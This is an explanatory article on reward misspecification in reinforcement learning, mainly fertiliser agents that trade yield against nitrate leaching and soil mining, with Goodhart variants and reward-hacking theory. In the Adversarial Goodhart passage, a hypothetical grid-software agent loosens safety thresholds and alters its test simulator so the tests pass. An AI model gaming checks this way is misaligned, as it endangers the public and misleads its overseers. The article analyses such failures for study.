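# Reward misspecification in applied reinforcement learning: how yield, nitrogen loss and other proxy objectives shape learned policies

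## Rewards, proxies and nitrogen in a field

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions that maximizes a numerical reward. Reward misspecification occurs when that reward differs from what the people responsible want in a way that can change which behaviour scores best. The problem arises wherever engineers apply agents to farms, power grids or fisheries, because the reward must be something an instrument or a model can measure.

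Nitrogen fertiliser gives a compact example. Baja, Kallenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive fertilizer management for optimizing nitrogen use efficiency with constrained reinforcement learning*, trained several agents to fertilise the same simulated field of Dutch winter wheat, and changed the reward from one agent to the next. The agent with a reward for profit applied much more nitrogen than the harvest removed. The agent with a reward for yield minus nitrogen loss had the opposite fault: its harvests typically removed more nitrogen than the field received, which runs down the soil. (The researchers had also set limits on the nitrogen balance of both agents, but training failed to enforce them.)

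### How an agent learns

A fertiliser agent makes decisions at fixed intervals. In *CropGym*, Overweg, Berghuijs and Athanasiadis (2021) chose a week, which they considered a natural interval for a farmer. The state of the field is the condition of the crop, soil and weather. At the start of each week, the agent observes part of that state, such as leaf area, soil nitrogen and the past week's rain. It then picks an action, here a dose of nitrogen between 0 and 120 kilograms per hectare in steps of 20. The crop grows for a week, the state changes, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The cycle repeats until harvest, so one episode is one growing season.

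The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes, and in recent work it is usually a neural network whose parameters change during training. Since the weather differs from year to year, the same policy earns a different return each season, and training therefore aims at the average, or expected, return. In symbols, the agent searches for the policy π that maximises

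J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T]

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r_T the reward at harvest, E the average over the seasons that the policy may meet, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive. Baja and colleagues set γ to 1, so that grain at harvest counts in full when the agent weighs a dose in March. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Nitrogen Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Crop Simulations*, used daily steps and, for one of their two algorithms, a γ of 0.99. Over a season of about 160 days that leaves the harvest with a fifth of its weight at the outset (0.99 to the power 160 is 0.20), while the penalty for fertiliser applied that day keeps all of its own. A setting that looks purely technical can shift the balance between grain and fertiliser.

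An agent learns by playing many seasons and adjusting its policy towards whatever earned more reward. Gautron, Padrón and colleagues (2022), in *gym-DSSAT*, compare this to the children's game in which a searcher hears only "hotter" or "colder". In the Iowa maize experiment of Wu and colleagues, the agent began with largely random doses. It over-fertilised and took heavy penalties for the first 200 seasons, and its return settled after about 800. Fertilising is harder than the children's game in that most of the signal comes late. A spring dose reduces the reward immediately, while any benefit comes at harvest, after months of weather that nobody could foresee.

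In this procedure, the farmer's reasons for wanting grain and the wishes of the people who drink the groundwater affect the policy only as far as someone has written them into the reward.

### Proxies and the ways they go wrong

The true objective is what those people want, whether or not anyone has written it down. For a wheat field, it might include a good harvest, a living for the farmer, clean water downstream and soil that will still grow wheat in thirty years. The proxy reward is the measurable quantity the agent trains on instead. Wageningen University & Research's plain-language account of Baja's work describes a good harvest as the positive reward and excessive fertiliser use as the negative one. To train an agent, somebody also has to decide how many kilograms of fertiliser are excessive and how much extra grain would justify using one more.

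A proxy can differ numerically from the true objective without being misspecified, as long as it ranks policies in the same order. Doubling every reward, or counting it in cents instead of euros, leaves the ranking unchanged, so the best policy stays the same. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this with the angle between two reward functions, which is zero exactly when both rank all policies in the same order.

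In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built flawed rewards on purpose and compared how agents of different strength responded to them. They distinguish three kinds of flawed reward.

A proxy can include the right concerns but weight them wrongly. Overweg and colleagues reward each week's grain growth beyond that of an unfertilised crop, and subtract β times the weight of fertiliser applied. At Dutch prices of the time, a β of about 1 matched the farmer's own costs. They trained with a β of 10 to reflect the damage that fertiliser does outside the farm. If 10 is right, a reward with a β of 1 has the same terms but gives pollution far too little weight.

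Pan and colleagues call a misspecification ontological when the reward uses the wrong measure for the right concept. In their example, the designers of a traffic controller want short commutes but reward high average speed. The reward used by Wu and colleagues is a farming example, because it measures maize "yield" as top weight, which is all the dry matter above ground. Farmers who grow maize for grain sell only the grain, and a policy that produces more stalk and leaf can increase top weight without increasing grain by as much.

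A proxy has **too narrow a scope** when it measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors traffic only on its highways may push congestion onto side streets. A fertiliser agent whose episode ends at harvest receives no penalty for nitrate that remains in the soil and washes out in November.

The categories overlap. The reward for yield minus nitrogen loss had no term for the soil's reserve. Pan and colleagues class such an omission as ontological, but it is also a weight of zero, and because depleted soil reduces yield in later years, it could equally be classed as a scope error. The classification is most useful as a checklist, because each kind of error has a different fix: new weights, a new measurement, or a reward that covers a longer period and a wider area.

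### Goodhart's law

The general principle behind these cases comes from economics. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote that central banks had found a steady statistical relation between the quantity of money, interest rates and national income, but that it broke down when they tried to steer the economy with monetary targets based on it. Karwowski and colleagues quote his conclusion that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The common paraphrase, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, goes back to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

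In reinforcement learning, the pressure comes from the search for a higher return. According to Karwowski and colleagues, early training typically improves both the proxy and the true objective, because the two rise together across ordinary policies. Past some point they are no longer correlated, and further training raises the proxy at the expense of the objective. The researchers compare this to exams, where marks follow knowledge until the incentive is strong enough for students to cheat.

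In a wheat field, yield is a reasonable guide to good farming while the crop is short of nitrogen, because more fertiliser produces more grain and the plants absorb much of what they get. Yield becomes a less reliable guide at higher doses, where the grain hardly responds and the extra nitrogen ends up outside the crop.

### Where the nitrogen goes

Plants use nitrogen to build proteins, including those that carry out photosynthesis. They take most of it from the soil as nitrate. Fertiliser supplies nitrate directly, or supplies ammonium or urea, which soil organisms convert to nitrate. Nitrate dissolves easily, and roots absorb it with water. The crop first stores nitrogen in its leaves and stems, then moves much of it into the grain as the grain fills. Harvesting the grain removes that nitrogen from the field.

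Some of the nitrogen never reaches the grain. Rain draining through the soil washes nitrate below the root zone (nitrate leaching), and the nitrate can then travel to groundwater and streams. In rivers and coastal waters it feeds algae, and oxygen can fall so low that marine life disappears, as Overweg and colleagues note. Soil bacteria turn another part of the nitrogen into gas, including nitrous oxide, a potent greenhouse gas. Nitrogen also escapes into the air as ammonia (volatilisation). *Managing soil N for productivity and sustainability* (Xin, Nepal and colleagues, 2025) gives both leaching and volatilisation as reasons why nitrogen is hard to manage.

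Crops also get nitrogen from soil organic matter, as microbes release some of its reserve every season. Gautron and colleagues point out that this indigenous supply is often the crop's first source. In Wu and colleagues' simulations of unirrigated maize in Florida, a single dose of 40 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare went with an uptake of 55 kilograms and leaching of 46, so at least 61 kilograms must have come from sources other than fertiliser. Raising the dose to 160 kilograms increased uptake by 31 kilograms, to 86, and leaching by 51, to 97.

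The timing of nitrogen fertiliser matters as much as the quantity. Maize takes up nitrogen fastest around silking, when the ears flower, and heavy rain can wash away nitrate that arrives long before then. If a dose comes too late, the crop may already have suffered from a lack of nitrogen. Researchers therefore treat fertilising as a sequence of decisions rather than one calculation at sowing.

Agronomists summarise the balance with two indicators. Nitrogen use efficiency (NUE) is the nitrogen in the harvested grain divided by the nitrogen supplied to the field:

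NUE = N_out / N_in

Nitrogen surplus is the difference between the same two quantities:

surplus = N_in − N_out

Baja and colleagues count fertiliser, the small amount of nitrogen in the seed and nitrogen from the atmosphere as supply. If a field receives 200 kilograms per hectare and the grain removes 150, its NUE is 0.75 and its surplus is 50 kilograms. If the field receives only 130 and the grain still removes 150, the NUE rises to 1.15 and the surplus falls to −20. The missing 20 kilograms, along with whatever leached, came from the soil's reserve. This depletion, called soil mining, makes the second result look more efficient. A farmer can continue it for some years before yields suffer, so it is easy to overlook in a single season's accounts.

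NUE should therefore fall within a range rather than be maximized or minimized. The EU Nitrogen Expert Panel, whose framework Baja and colleagues adopt, sets the desirable range at 0.5 to 0.9. It treats lower values as inefficient and higher values as a risk of soil mining. The panel also wants the surplus to stay between 0 and 80 kilograms per hectare. If a field receives 200 kilograms per hectare, the grain must remove between 120 and 180 to meet both rules. Surplus does not measure pollution, because some of the surplus nitrogen stays in straw, roots and soil. Two policies with very different surpluses can therefore lose similar amounts of nitrogen within the season.

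Yield flattens as nitrogen rises because crops also need other things. A crop short of nitrogen has thin, pale foliage, so extra nitrogen helps it grow more leaf and catch more light. Once the leaves intercept most of the sunlight, growth depends mainly on light, water, temperature and the variety's own limits. In the Iowa simulations of Wu and colleagues, increasing a single dose by 75%, from 160 to 280 kilograms per hectare, raised the top weight by less than 3%. The plants absorbed 24% more nitrogen, but most of it raised the nitrogen concentration of their tissue instead of adding growth. Leaching up to harvest stayed at 0.11 kilograms per hectare, although the plants took up only 53 of the additional 120 kilograms. A reward that stops at harvest therefore registers almost no harm from the larger dose, regardless of how much of the remaining nitrogen is lost the following winter.

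On this flat part of the curve, yield changes very little with the nitrogen dose. Smaller terms in the reward, such as the price of fertiliser or a penalty on leaching, therefore determine which dose the agent learns to apply, and two rewards that both look sensible can lead to very different doses.

### Crop simulators

The agents described so far trained in crop simulators and never managed a real field. These programs compute crop growth, soil water and soil nitrogen day by day from weather and management. For each day, the program calculates how much light the leaves catch and how much new plant matter that light can produce, reduces the amount if water or nitrogen is short, and divides the result among roots, leaves, stems and grain. It also updates the soil to account for rain, drainage that carries nitrate away, nitrogen released by organic matter, and uptake by roots. The next day's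 calculation starts from the updated crop and soil.

Three simulators recur in this research. DSSAT (Decision Support System for Agrotechnology Transfer) has been developed for more than thirty years and covers 42 crops. WOFOST (World Food Studies) comes from Wageningen in the Netherlands and is part of the European Union's harvest forecasting system. A recent extension tracks nitrate and ammonium through separate soil layers. Cycles, from Penn State, runs over many years and carries soil carbon and nitrogen from one crop to the next, so it can represent slow changes that a one-season episode misses. Crop simulators traditionally ran from sowing to maturity on a plan fixed in advance. Gautron and colleagues built an interface that pauses DSSAT every day so an agent can observe the field and act.

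Agents are trained in simulation mainly because it is fast. A field provides only one season a year, and an agent needs a great many. Baja and colleagues trained each of their agents for three million weekly steps, roughly 70,000 seasons of winter wheat. Wu and colleagues report that DSSAT can simulate millions of days in a few minutes. Cost is another reason, which *NDRL* (2025), a study of cotton in Xinjiang, cites along with the slowness of field trials. Agents also make mostly bad decisions early in training, which would pollute a real catchment but are harmless in a simulation.

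A simulator can rerun the same season without fertiliser, which is impossible in a field, and the reward of Overweg and colleagues depends on that comparison. It can also report how much nitrate drains past the roots each day, which farmers rarely measure, so designers can include it in the reward. However, the agent then learns about leaching only as the simulator models it. *AgriManager* (Gui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines DSSAT, WOFOST and Cycles in one framework, but all of its evaluation is still in simulation, with farm trials yet to come.

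### What researchers disagree about

Researchers who agree that a reward leaves something out still disagree about how to fix it. Some would price every effect and add the prices together in one reward. Others would reward a better indicator, such as NUE. Another option is to keep the reward narrow and set firm limits on leaching or emissions. Some would keep the objectives separate so that people can see the trade-offs and choose among them. Others would have the agent learn the objective from people's judgements or from a statement in ordinary language.

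Much of the disagreement concerns three questions of fact: whether stronger optimisation worsens the effects of a flawed reward, whether narrow rewards do comparable harm in energy systems and fisheries, and whether bad policies are caused by the reward or by the simulator used in training.

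## Why maximising an incomplete reward harms what it leaves out

All of these remedies answer the same problem, and a field with a single decision is enough to produce it. The field below is invented, with round numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A farmer spreads N kilograms of nitrogen per hectare once, in spring. Yield and leaching, also in kilograms per hectare, then follow

yield = 6000 + 40N − 0.1N²

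leaching = 0.001N²

The grain is 1.8% nitrogen. Fertiliser is the only supply, so any other nitrogen in the crop comes out of the soil's reserve.

An agent that maximises yield raises the fertiliser dose until another kilogram adds no grain. This happens at N = 200, where the slope of the yield curve, 40 − 0.2N, reaches zero. The harvest contains 180 kilograms of nitrogen, which leaves an acceptable surplus of 20, but 40 kilograms leach. If the designer then subtracts 5 kilograms of grain from the reward for each kilogram of fertiliser, the best dose falls to 175, where the slope equals 5. This lowers leaching to about 31 kilograms and reduces yield by less than 1%, but the surplus falls to about −4.

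The designer then subtracts 50 kilograms of grain from the reward for each kilogram of nitrogen leached. The optimum solves 40 − 0.2N − 5 − 0.1N = 0, so N is about 117. Leaching falls again, to about 14 kilograms, and the harvest now removes 51 kilograms more nitrogen than the field received. If the designer rewards only low leaching, the agent applies no nitrogen.

| Reward | Dose | Yield | Leaching | Surplus |
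|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 200 | 10,000 | 40 | +20 |
| Yield, less 5 per kg of fertiliser | 175 | 9,938 | 31 | −4 |
| The same, less 50 per kg leached | 117 | 9,306 | 14 | −51 |
| Low leaching only | 0 | 6,000 | 0 | −108 |

Each fix to the yield reward improved the quantity it added and shifted the harm to one the reward still left out. Soil depletion was the last of these harms because the yield formula covers only one season. A further penalty of 20 kilograms of grain for each kilogram of nitrogen mined from the soil would raise the dose back to about 178 and leaching to about 32. The reward would then include every quantity, and the remaining dispute would be about how much weight to give each one.

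### Indifference and trade-off

Leaving a quantity out of the reward can cause harm in two ways. The first is that the agent may be indifferent to that quantity. If yield in the invented field stayed at 10,000 kilograms for every dose above 200, a dose of 400 would earn the same reward as a dose of 200, although it leaches 160 kilograms instead of 40. The agent's choice between them would depend on arbitrary factors, such as the starting parameters of its network. This can happen when the reward doesn't subtract the cost of fertiliser.

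The other is a trade-off. On the original curve, raising the dose from 190 to 200 adds 10 kilograms of grain, a thousandth of the harvest, and leaches another 3.9 kilograms of nitrogen. If each kilogram leached is valued at 50 kilograms of grain, the extra leaching is equivalent to losing 195 kilograms of grain. Any agent that finds the maximum of the yield reward will make this trade, because the reward counts only the grain harvested.

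The two problems need different remedies. A small penalty of 0.1 kilograms of grain per kilogram of fertiliser ends the indifference, because every dose far above 200 now scores worse than 200. On the original curve, the same penalty only lowers the best dose from 200 to 199.5, so improving the trade-off requires a penalty of roughly the right size.

### The omitted-attribute theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which there is no limit to how bad the trade-off can get. In its model, people value L attributes of the world, each with a lowest possible level, and utility U rises with every attribute. Resources are finite and increasing any attribute uses some of them, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. The designer writes a proxy that rises with each of J attributes, where J is less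 than L, and leaves out the rest. A robot then moves through feasible states until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value.

If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

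The main theorem is that, for any level u, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually drives total utility down to u or below, provided that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. It assumes that, for every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that going far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. One state in this set has the highest proxy score, but lowering an omitted attribute a little and raising a mentioned one gives a feasible state that scores higher. The proxy's maximum therefore lies outside the set, and a robot that keeps approaching the maximum must leave the set. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that where the assumption fails, some incomplete proxy can rise to its maximum while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

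The assumption usually holds because of diminishing returns. The researchers define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. The theorem applies if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows and some technical conditions hold. Their example is a recommender system that divides limited attention among advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Whichever two of the four the designer rewards, total utility may rise at first but eventually falls below its starting point.

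The result fails when the omitted attributes cannot fall far enough to matter, or when the robot must keep them constant. It can also fail when people revise the proxy as conditions change. If they always reward the attributes with the highest current sensitivity, each small step improves utility, as long as the robot moves slowly enough for them to react and destroys resources only when doing so increases the proxy.

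The invented field does not meet the theorem's conditions either. The theorem requires that giving up more clean water make room for more grain, but above 200 kilograms a larger dose reduces the harvest. The yield agent therefore stops at that dose, and leaching stops at 40 kilograms, although the agent could pollute more. An agent that also controls irrigation, or decides whether to plough up pasture, has more ways to gain grain by giving up clean water and soil, so it comes closer to meeting the conditions.

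### Paying for one task among several

Economists had reached a similar result about employees three decades earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discussed the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and writing, and argued that a fixed salary would be better.

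Holmstrom and Milgrom formalise this with a building contractor who divides attention between work the homeowner can measure, such as finishing on time, and work nobody can measure, such as care over details. The job is worthless without some of the unmeasured work, and the contractor is willing to put in some effort without a bonus. They prove that, under these conditions, the best contract among those linear in the measurement pays a fixed wage. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes a minute spent on punctuality worth more to the contractor than a minute spent on care, so the contractor neglects care entirely and the job loses its value. Without a bonus, the contractor has no reason to favour either and is willing to divide attention as the homeowner wishes.

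Their general formula for two tasks shows how much depends on whether the tasks compete. If only the first is measurable, the best bonus rate for it is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task, r is the worker's aversion to risk and σ² is the noise in the measurement. The C terms describe the curvature of the cost of effort. C₁₂ is positive when work on one task makes work on the other more burdensome, and the second term of the numerator then reduces the bonus and can make it negative. When C₁₂ is negative, work on one task makes work on the other easier, and the bonus should be larger than it would be for the first task alone.

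The researchers apply the same reasoning to equipment. Workers on piece rates may wear out machines that belong to the firm, so strong incentives for output suit people who own the machines they use. On a farm, the corresponding asset is the soil, and an agent whose episode ends at harvest resembles a worker who will never use the machine again. Adding the value of the remaining soil nitrogen to the agent's final reward would give it more of an owner's incentive to preserve the soil.

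A fixed wage can work for people because they do some work for its own sake, but an agent with a constant reward has nothing to learn from. Designers can still follow the economic advice to weaken the reward for the measured task or restrict what the agent may do.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI agents. They assume that an agent divides a fixed budget of effort, with diminishing returns, among several dimensions of quality, and that its evaluation covers only some of them. They prove that the dimensions left out never get more than the ideal amount of effort, and generally get less. They also observe that developers who patch one form of gaming tend to meet another along a dimension they were not monitoring, much like the designer in the invented field. The proof depends on the effort budget, but a fertiliser agent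 has no effort to divide between grain and leaching, since one dose produces both. The model fits better where an agent divides a scarce input, such as water that could go either to a crop or to a river.

### Unhackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked a stricter question: which proxies could never mislead, however the agent searches? They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. In symbols, with J₁ the expected return under one reward and J₂ under the other, some pair of policies has

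J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. This definition allows ties, so a proxy may score two policies equally even when the true objective ranks one above the other.

Suppose the true objective in the invented field is yield minus both charges, 5 for fertiliser and 50 for leaching, and the agent may apply only 0, 60 or 120 kilograms. The proxy, yield alone, gives 6,000, 8,040 and 9,360. The true objective gives 6,000, 7,560 and 8,040. Both rise with the dose, so the pair is unhackable over these three policies.

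If the agent can randomise, it could apply 120 kilograms with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise. This policy's expected yield is 8,352, which is higher than that of a steady 60 kilograms, but its expected true return is 7,428, which is lower than that of the steady dose. Allowing randomisation has therefore made the pair of rewards hackable, although the rewards and the doses are the same as before.

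Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Unhackable means that no change of policy raises the expected return under one reward while lowering it under the other. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. When policies can vary freely, these frequencies can shift slightly in any direction. If the two sums rise in different directions, some small shift raises one and lowers the other.

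The result still holds when we consider only policies within any fixed margin of the best return, or only nearly deterministic policies, because both sets leave room for small shifts in every direction. For a finite set of policies, however, every reward has some other, non-constant reward that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the original reward until two policies tie, just before their ranking would reverse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the action frequencies of the policies must not all lie on one line.

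Such a proxy exists, but a designer may have written a different one. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot cleans any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. Leaving the kitchen out of the reward is harmless, but leaving out the bedroom as well is harmful, because a robot that cleans only the attic then scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms. Their rule of thumb is that the omitted details, taken together, should matter less than any single detail in the reward.

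*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that the definition is so strict that it rules out almost every proxy, and argues for a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that knowing a pair is hackable does not reveal whether the agent's final policy is good or bad. The invented field supports both objections. Under the true objective, using no fertiliser scores 6,000, the yield agent's 200 kilograms scores 7,000, and the best dose scores 8,042. The proxy is hackable, but maximising it still captures about half of the possible gain over using no fertiliser.

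### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In the invented field, yield is measured accurately at every dose, so the harm comes entirely from what the reward omits. Proxies can also fail because their statistical relationship with the goal breaks down, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise in the measurement. A breeder who tests a hundred wheat lines for one season and keeps the highest-yielding one selects for both good genes and a lucky plot. If luck and genes contribute equally to the variation in yield and both follow a bell curve, then on average half of the winner's lead over the mean is luck. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but the breeder can correct for it by lowering the estimate of the winner's yield.

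*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when selection leads to conditions where the previously observed relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, wind speed changes with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, so an engineer who extrapolates from low masts to very high turbines may choose badly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this variant harder to anticipate than noise, because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation increases.

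In *causal Goodhart*, acting on the proxy changes its relationship to the goal. For example, if a developer uses a wind map to pick a windy valley and fills it with turbines, the turbines slow the wind that the map recorded.

*Adversarial Goodhart* requires another party with different goals. If a water authority pays farmers for low nitrate in soil samples taken on a fixed date, some will spread their fertiliser the day after. An AI agent can also be that party. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.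 Outages become rarer, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

### When an incomplete reward does no harm

Every practical reward is incomplete, but most do not lead to disaster. Marklund and colleagues themselves describe most published cases of reward hacking as benign and usually easy to fix. An omission does little or no harm in three circumstances.

The omitted good may be correlated with something in the reward. In the invented field, a penalty of 16.7 kilograms of grain per kilogram of fertiliser, and none for leaching, produces the same dose of 117 kilograms as separate penalties for fertiliser and leaching. Overweg and colleagues used a high fertiliser penalty in this way to represent environmental damage. The single penalty is an exact substitute only because the agent chooses nothing but the dose. If the agent also chose the date, it could apply the same 117 kilograms just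 before or just after heavy rain, and leaching would differ even though the fertiliser penalty stayed the same.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out how much correlation is worth. They write the proxy as the goal plus a gap, and suppose that both follow bell curves, with variance a for the goal, variance b for the gap and covariance c between them. Among options whose proxy score exceeds a high threshold m, the average value of the goal is approximately

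m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If the goal varies more than the gap, this keeps rising with m, so harder selection on the proxy still improves the goal. This can change when extreme gaps are much more common than a bell curve predicts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already shown that the frequency of such extremes determines whether over-optimisation is useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the goal falls to its minimum as the proxy rises. In farming, physical limits probably limit the damage, since a field cannot leach more nitrate than it holds.

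A second safeguard is a *flat optimum* in the true objective. If the designer of the invented field sets the leaching charge at 40 instead of 50, the agent applies 125 kilograms instead of 117, and the true return falls by about 10 out of 8,042. Omitting the charge lowers it by 510. A rough charge is therefore almost as good as an exact one, and much better than none. Flatness in the proxy has the opposite effect, as the step from 190 to 200 kilograms showed.

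The third is a *limited set of actions*. With a choice of 0, 60 or 120 kilograms, the yield agent applies 120, which is also the best of the three under the true objective. The lottery that made the pair hackable does no damage, because an agent that maximises yield has no reason to choose it. Even when both objectives favour the same action, though, training may not reach it. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), learning can stall near a poor option if the agent already favours it and it earns a mediocre reward.

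The safety of a short list also depends on which doses the designer includes. If the designer adds a dose of 180 kilograms, the yield agent switches to it because it produces another 600 kilograms of grain, and the true return drops from 8,040 to 7,440.

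## The view that every effect should be priced in one reward

The most direct remedy for an omitted effect is to give it a weight and subtract it from the reward. The designer decides how many kilograms of grain to give up to keep one kilogram of nitrogen out of the groundwater, and the agent then treats leaching like any other penalty. On this view, a yield reward that leads to pollution is incomplete and should be repaired by adding the missing effect.

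### The case for a single sum

*Non-Linear Model-Based Sequential Decision-Making in Agriculture* (2025) sets out the simplest version, in which profit replaces yield as the objective. If f(N) is the yield at dose N, p the price of grain and c the price of nitrogen, then

profit = p·f(N) − c·N

Profit is highest at the nitrogen dose N where the value of the extra yield from the last kilogram equals the price of that kilogram. This gives p·f′(N) = c, where p is the crop price, f(N) is the yield and c is the price of nitrogen per kilogram. If D(N) is the pollution damage in money, the best dose for the farmer and neighbours together satisfies p·f′(N) = c + D′(N). These prices determine the dose, so nobody has to decide beforehand how much fertiliser is excessive.

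Many of these prices are public, and farmers already use them. *Learning-based agricultural management in partially observable environments subject to climate variability* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) took its reward weights for Iowa maize from actual prices in four years. One kilogram of nitrogen cost as much as 6.8 kilograms of maize in 1965 and 4.8 in 2020. When prices change, the designer changes two numbers and retrains the agent.

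A sum is also easy to inspect. If the formula omits an effect, that effect has a price of zero, and any reader can object and propose a better figure. Agronomists who train no agents also add up benefits and costs this way. *Correcting Apparent Priming Bias Unveils Fertilizer Nitrogen‐Risk Archetypes of Surplus and Depletion*, a study of Asian rice, subtracts the cost of fertiliser and the environmental cost of escaped nitrogen from the value of the harvest.

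### Weights as exchange rates

Only the ratios between weights affect the policy, so each weight is easiest to read as an exchange rate in kilograms of grain. The CropGym reward of Overweg and colleagues has one such rate, β. Over a season, the weekly rewards add up to the crop's harvest minus the harvest of an unfertilised crop, minus β times the fertiliser applied. The fertiliser doses don't affect the unfertilised harvest, so subtracting it leaves the best policy unchanged. The subtraction also removes much of the variation caused by weather, since a sunny year favours both crops.

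With β at 10, each kilogram of fertiliser must add at least 10 kilograms of grain to break even, so the standard Dutch schedule in the comparison, three doses of 60 kilograms, must add 1,800 kilograms. The trained agent scored higher than this schedule in three of four test years but harvested somewhat less in two.

CropGym charges for fertiliser wherever it ends up. Wu and colleagues added a separate charge for leaching:

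return = 0.1 × yield − 0.1 × nitrogen applied − 0.1 × nitrate leached − penalty for exceeding a seasonal limit

"Yield" here means top weight, the combined weight of stalk, leaf and grain. Because the reward weights its terms equally, it subtracts as much for a kilogram of nitrogen, whether applied or leached, as it adds for a kilogram of top weight. That penalty is low, given that a kilogram of nitrogen alone cost as much as at least 4.8 kilograms of grain in all four years that Wang and colleagues priced.

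In Iowa the leaching term had almost no effect. The trained policy leached 0.12 kilograms per hectare, which took 0.012 points off a return of 2,147. A weight a hundred times larger would have taken off 1.2 points. The fixed schedules leached about as little, so their penalties would have been nearly the same.

In Florida, nearly all of the agent's reward for reducing leaching came from extra growth, not from the leaching penalty. The agent applied 80 kilograms of nitrogen and leached 33, while a single early dose of the same size leached 65. Better timing kept the nitrogen within reach of the roots. The 32 kilograms saved were worth only 3.2 points to the agent, while the 1,638 kilograms of additional plant matter were worth 164. A term's influence on a policy depends on its weight multiplied by how much the available policies differ in the quantity it measures, so it can't be determined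 from the formula alone.

### Five rewards for the same maize

The fullest test of prices comes from Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. They trained agents to fertilise and irrigate maize in DSSAT, using one season in Florida and one in Zaragoza, Spain. Each day the agent could apply up to 160 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare and up to 24 millimetres of water. The return was a weighted yield minus weighted nitrogen, water and leaching, and the researchers varied the weights:

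| Reward | Yield (kg) | Nitrogen (kg) | Water (mm) | Leaching (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0.158 | 0.79 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Free water | 0.158 | 0.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Free nitrogen | 0.158 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Doubled nitrogen price | 0.158 | 1.58 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Leaching penalty | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The first four rewards are in dollars per hectare. The table below shows the policies they led to in Florida, along with a baseline from the local production guide. The last column gives each policy's profit at the real prices.

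| Policy | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Water (mm) | Leaching (kg/ha) | Yield (kg/ha) | Profit ($/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production guide | 360 | 394 | 213 | 10,772 | 984 |
| Profit | 200 | 120 | 36 | 10,852 | 1,425 |
| Free water | 200 | 732 | 59 | 11,244 | 813 |
| Free nitrogen | 19,920 | 108 | 6,205 | 10,865 | about −14,000 |
| Doubled nitrogen price | 160 | 102 | 35 | 10,358 | 1,398 |
| Leaching penalty | 200 | 138 | 39 | 10,926 | 1,417 |

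The profit agent's results support the pricing view. Its reward has no term for pollution, yet its policy leached 83% less nitrogen than following the production guide did, because wasted nitrogen and water cost money. Training on both inputs together also earned more than training on either alone. When Tao and colleagues trained an agent on nitrogen alone, with irrigation set by the guide, profit was 1,062 dollars. It was 1,351 dollars with training on irrigation alone and 1,425 dollars with training on both.

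The free-nitrogen agent applied about a hundred times as much fertiliser as the profit agent, equivalent to the maximum daily dose on about 125 days, but gained almost nothing even under its own reward. The published scores under that reward are 1,598 for its policy and 1,538 for the profit policy, a gap of 60 dollars. The 1,538 looks like a misprint for 1,583, which is what the weights give for the profit policy's yield and water. With that correction, the gap is 15 dollars, of which 13 come from the free-nitrogen policy using less water. The remaining two dollars are the value of the 13 kilograms of maize gained from an extra 19,720 kilograms of nitrogen.

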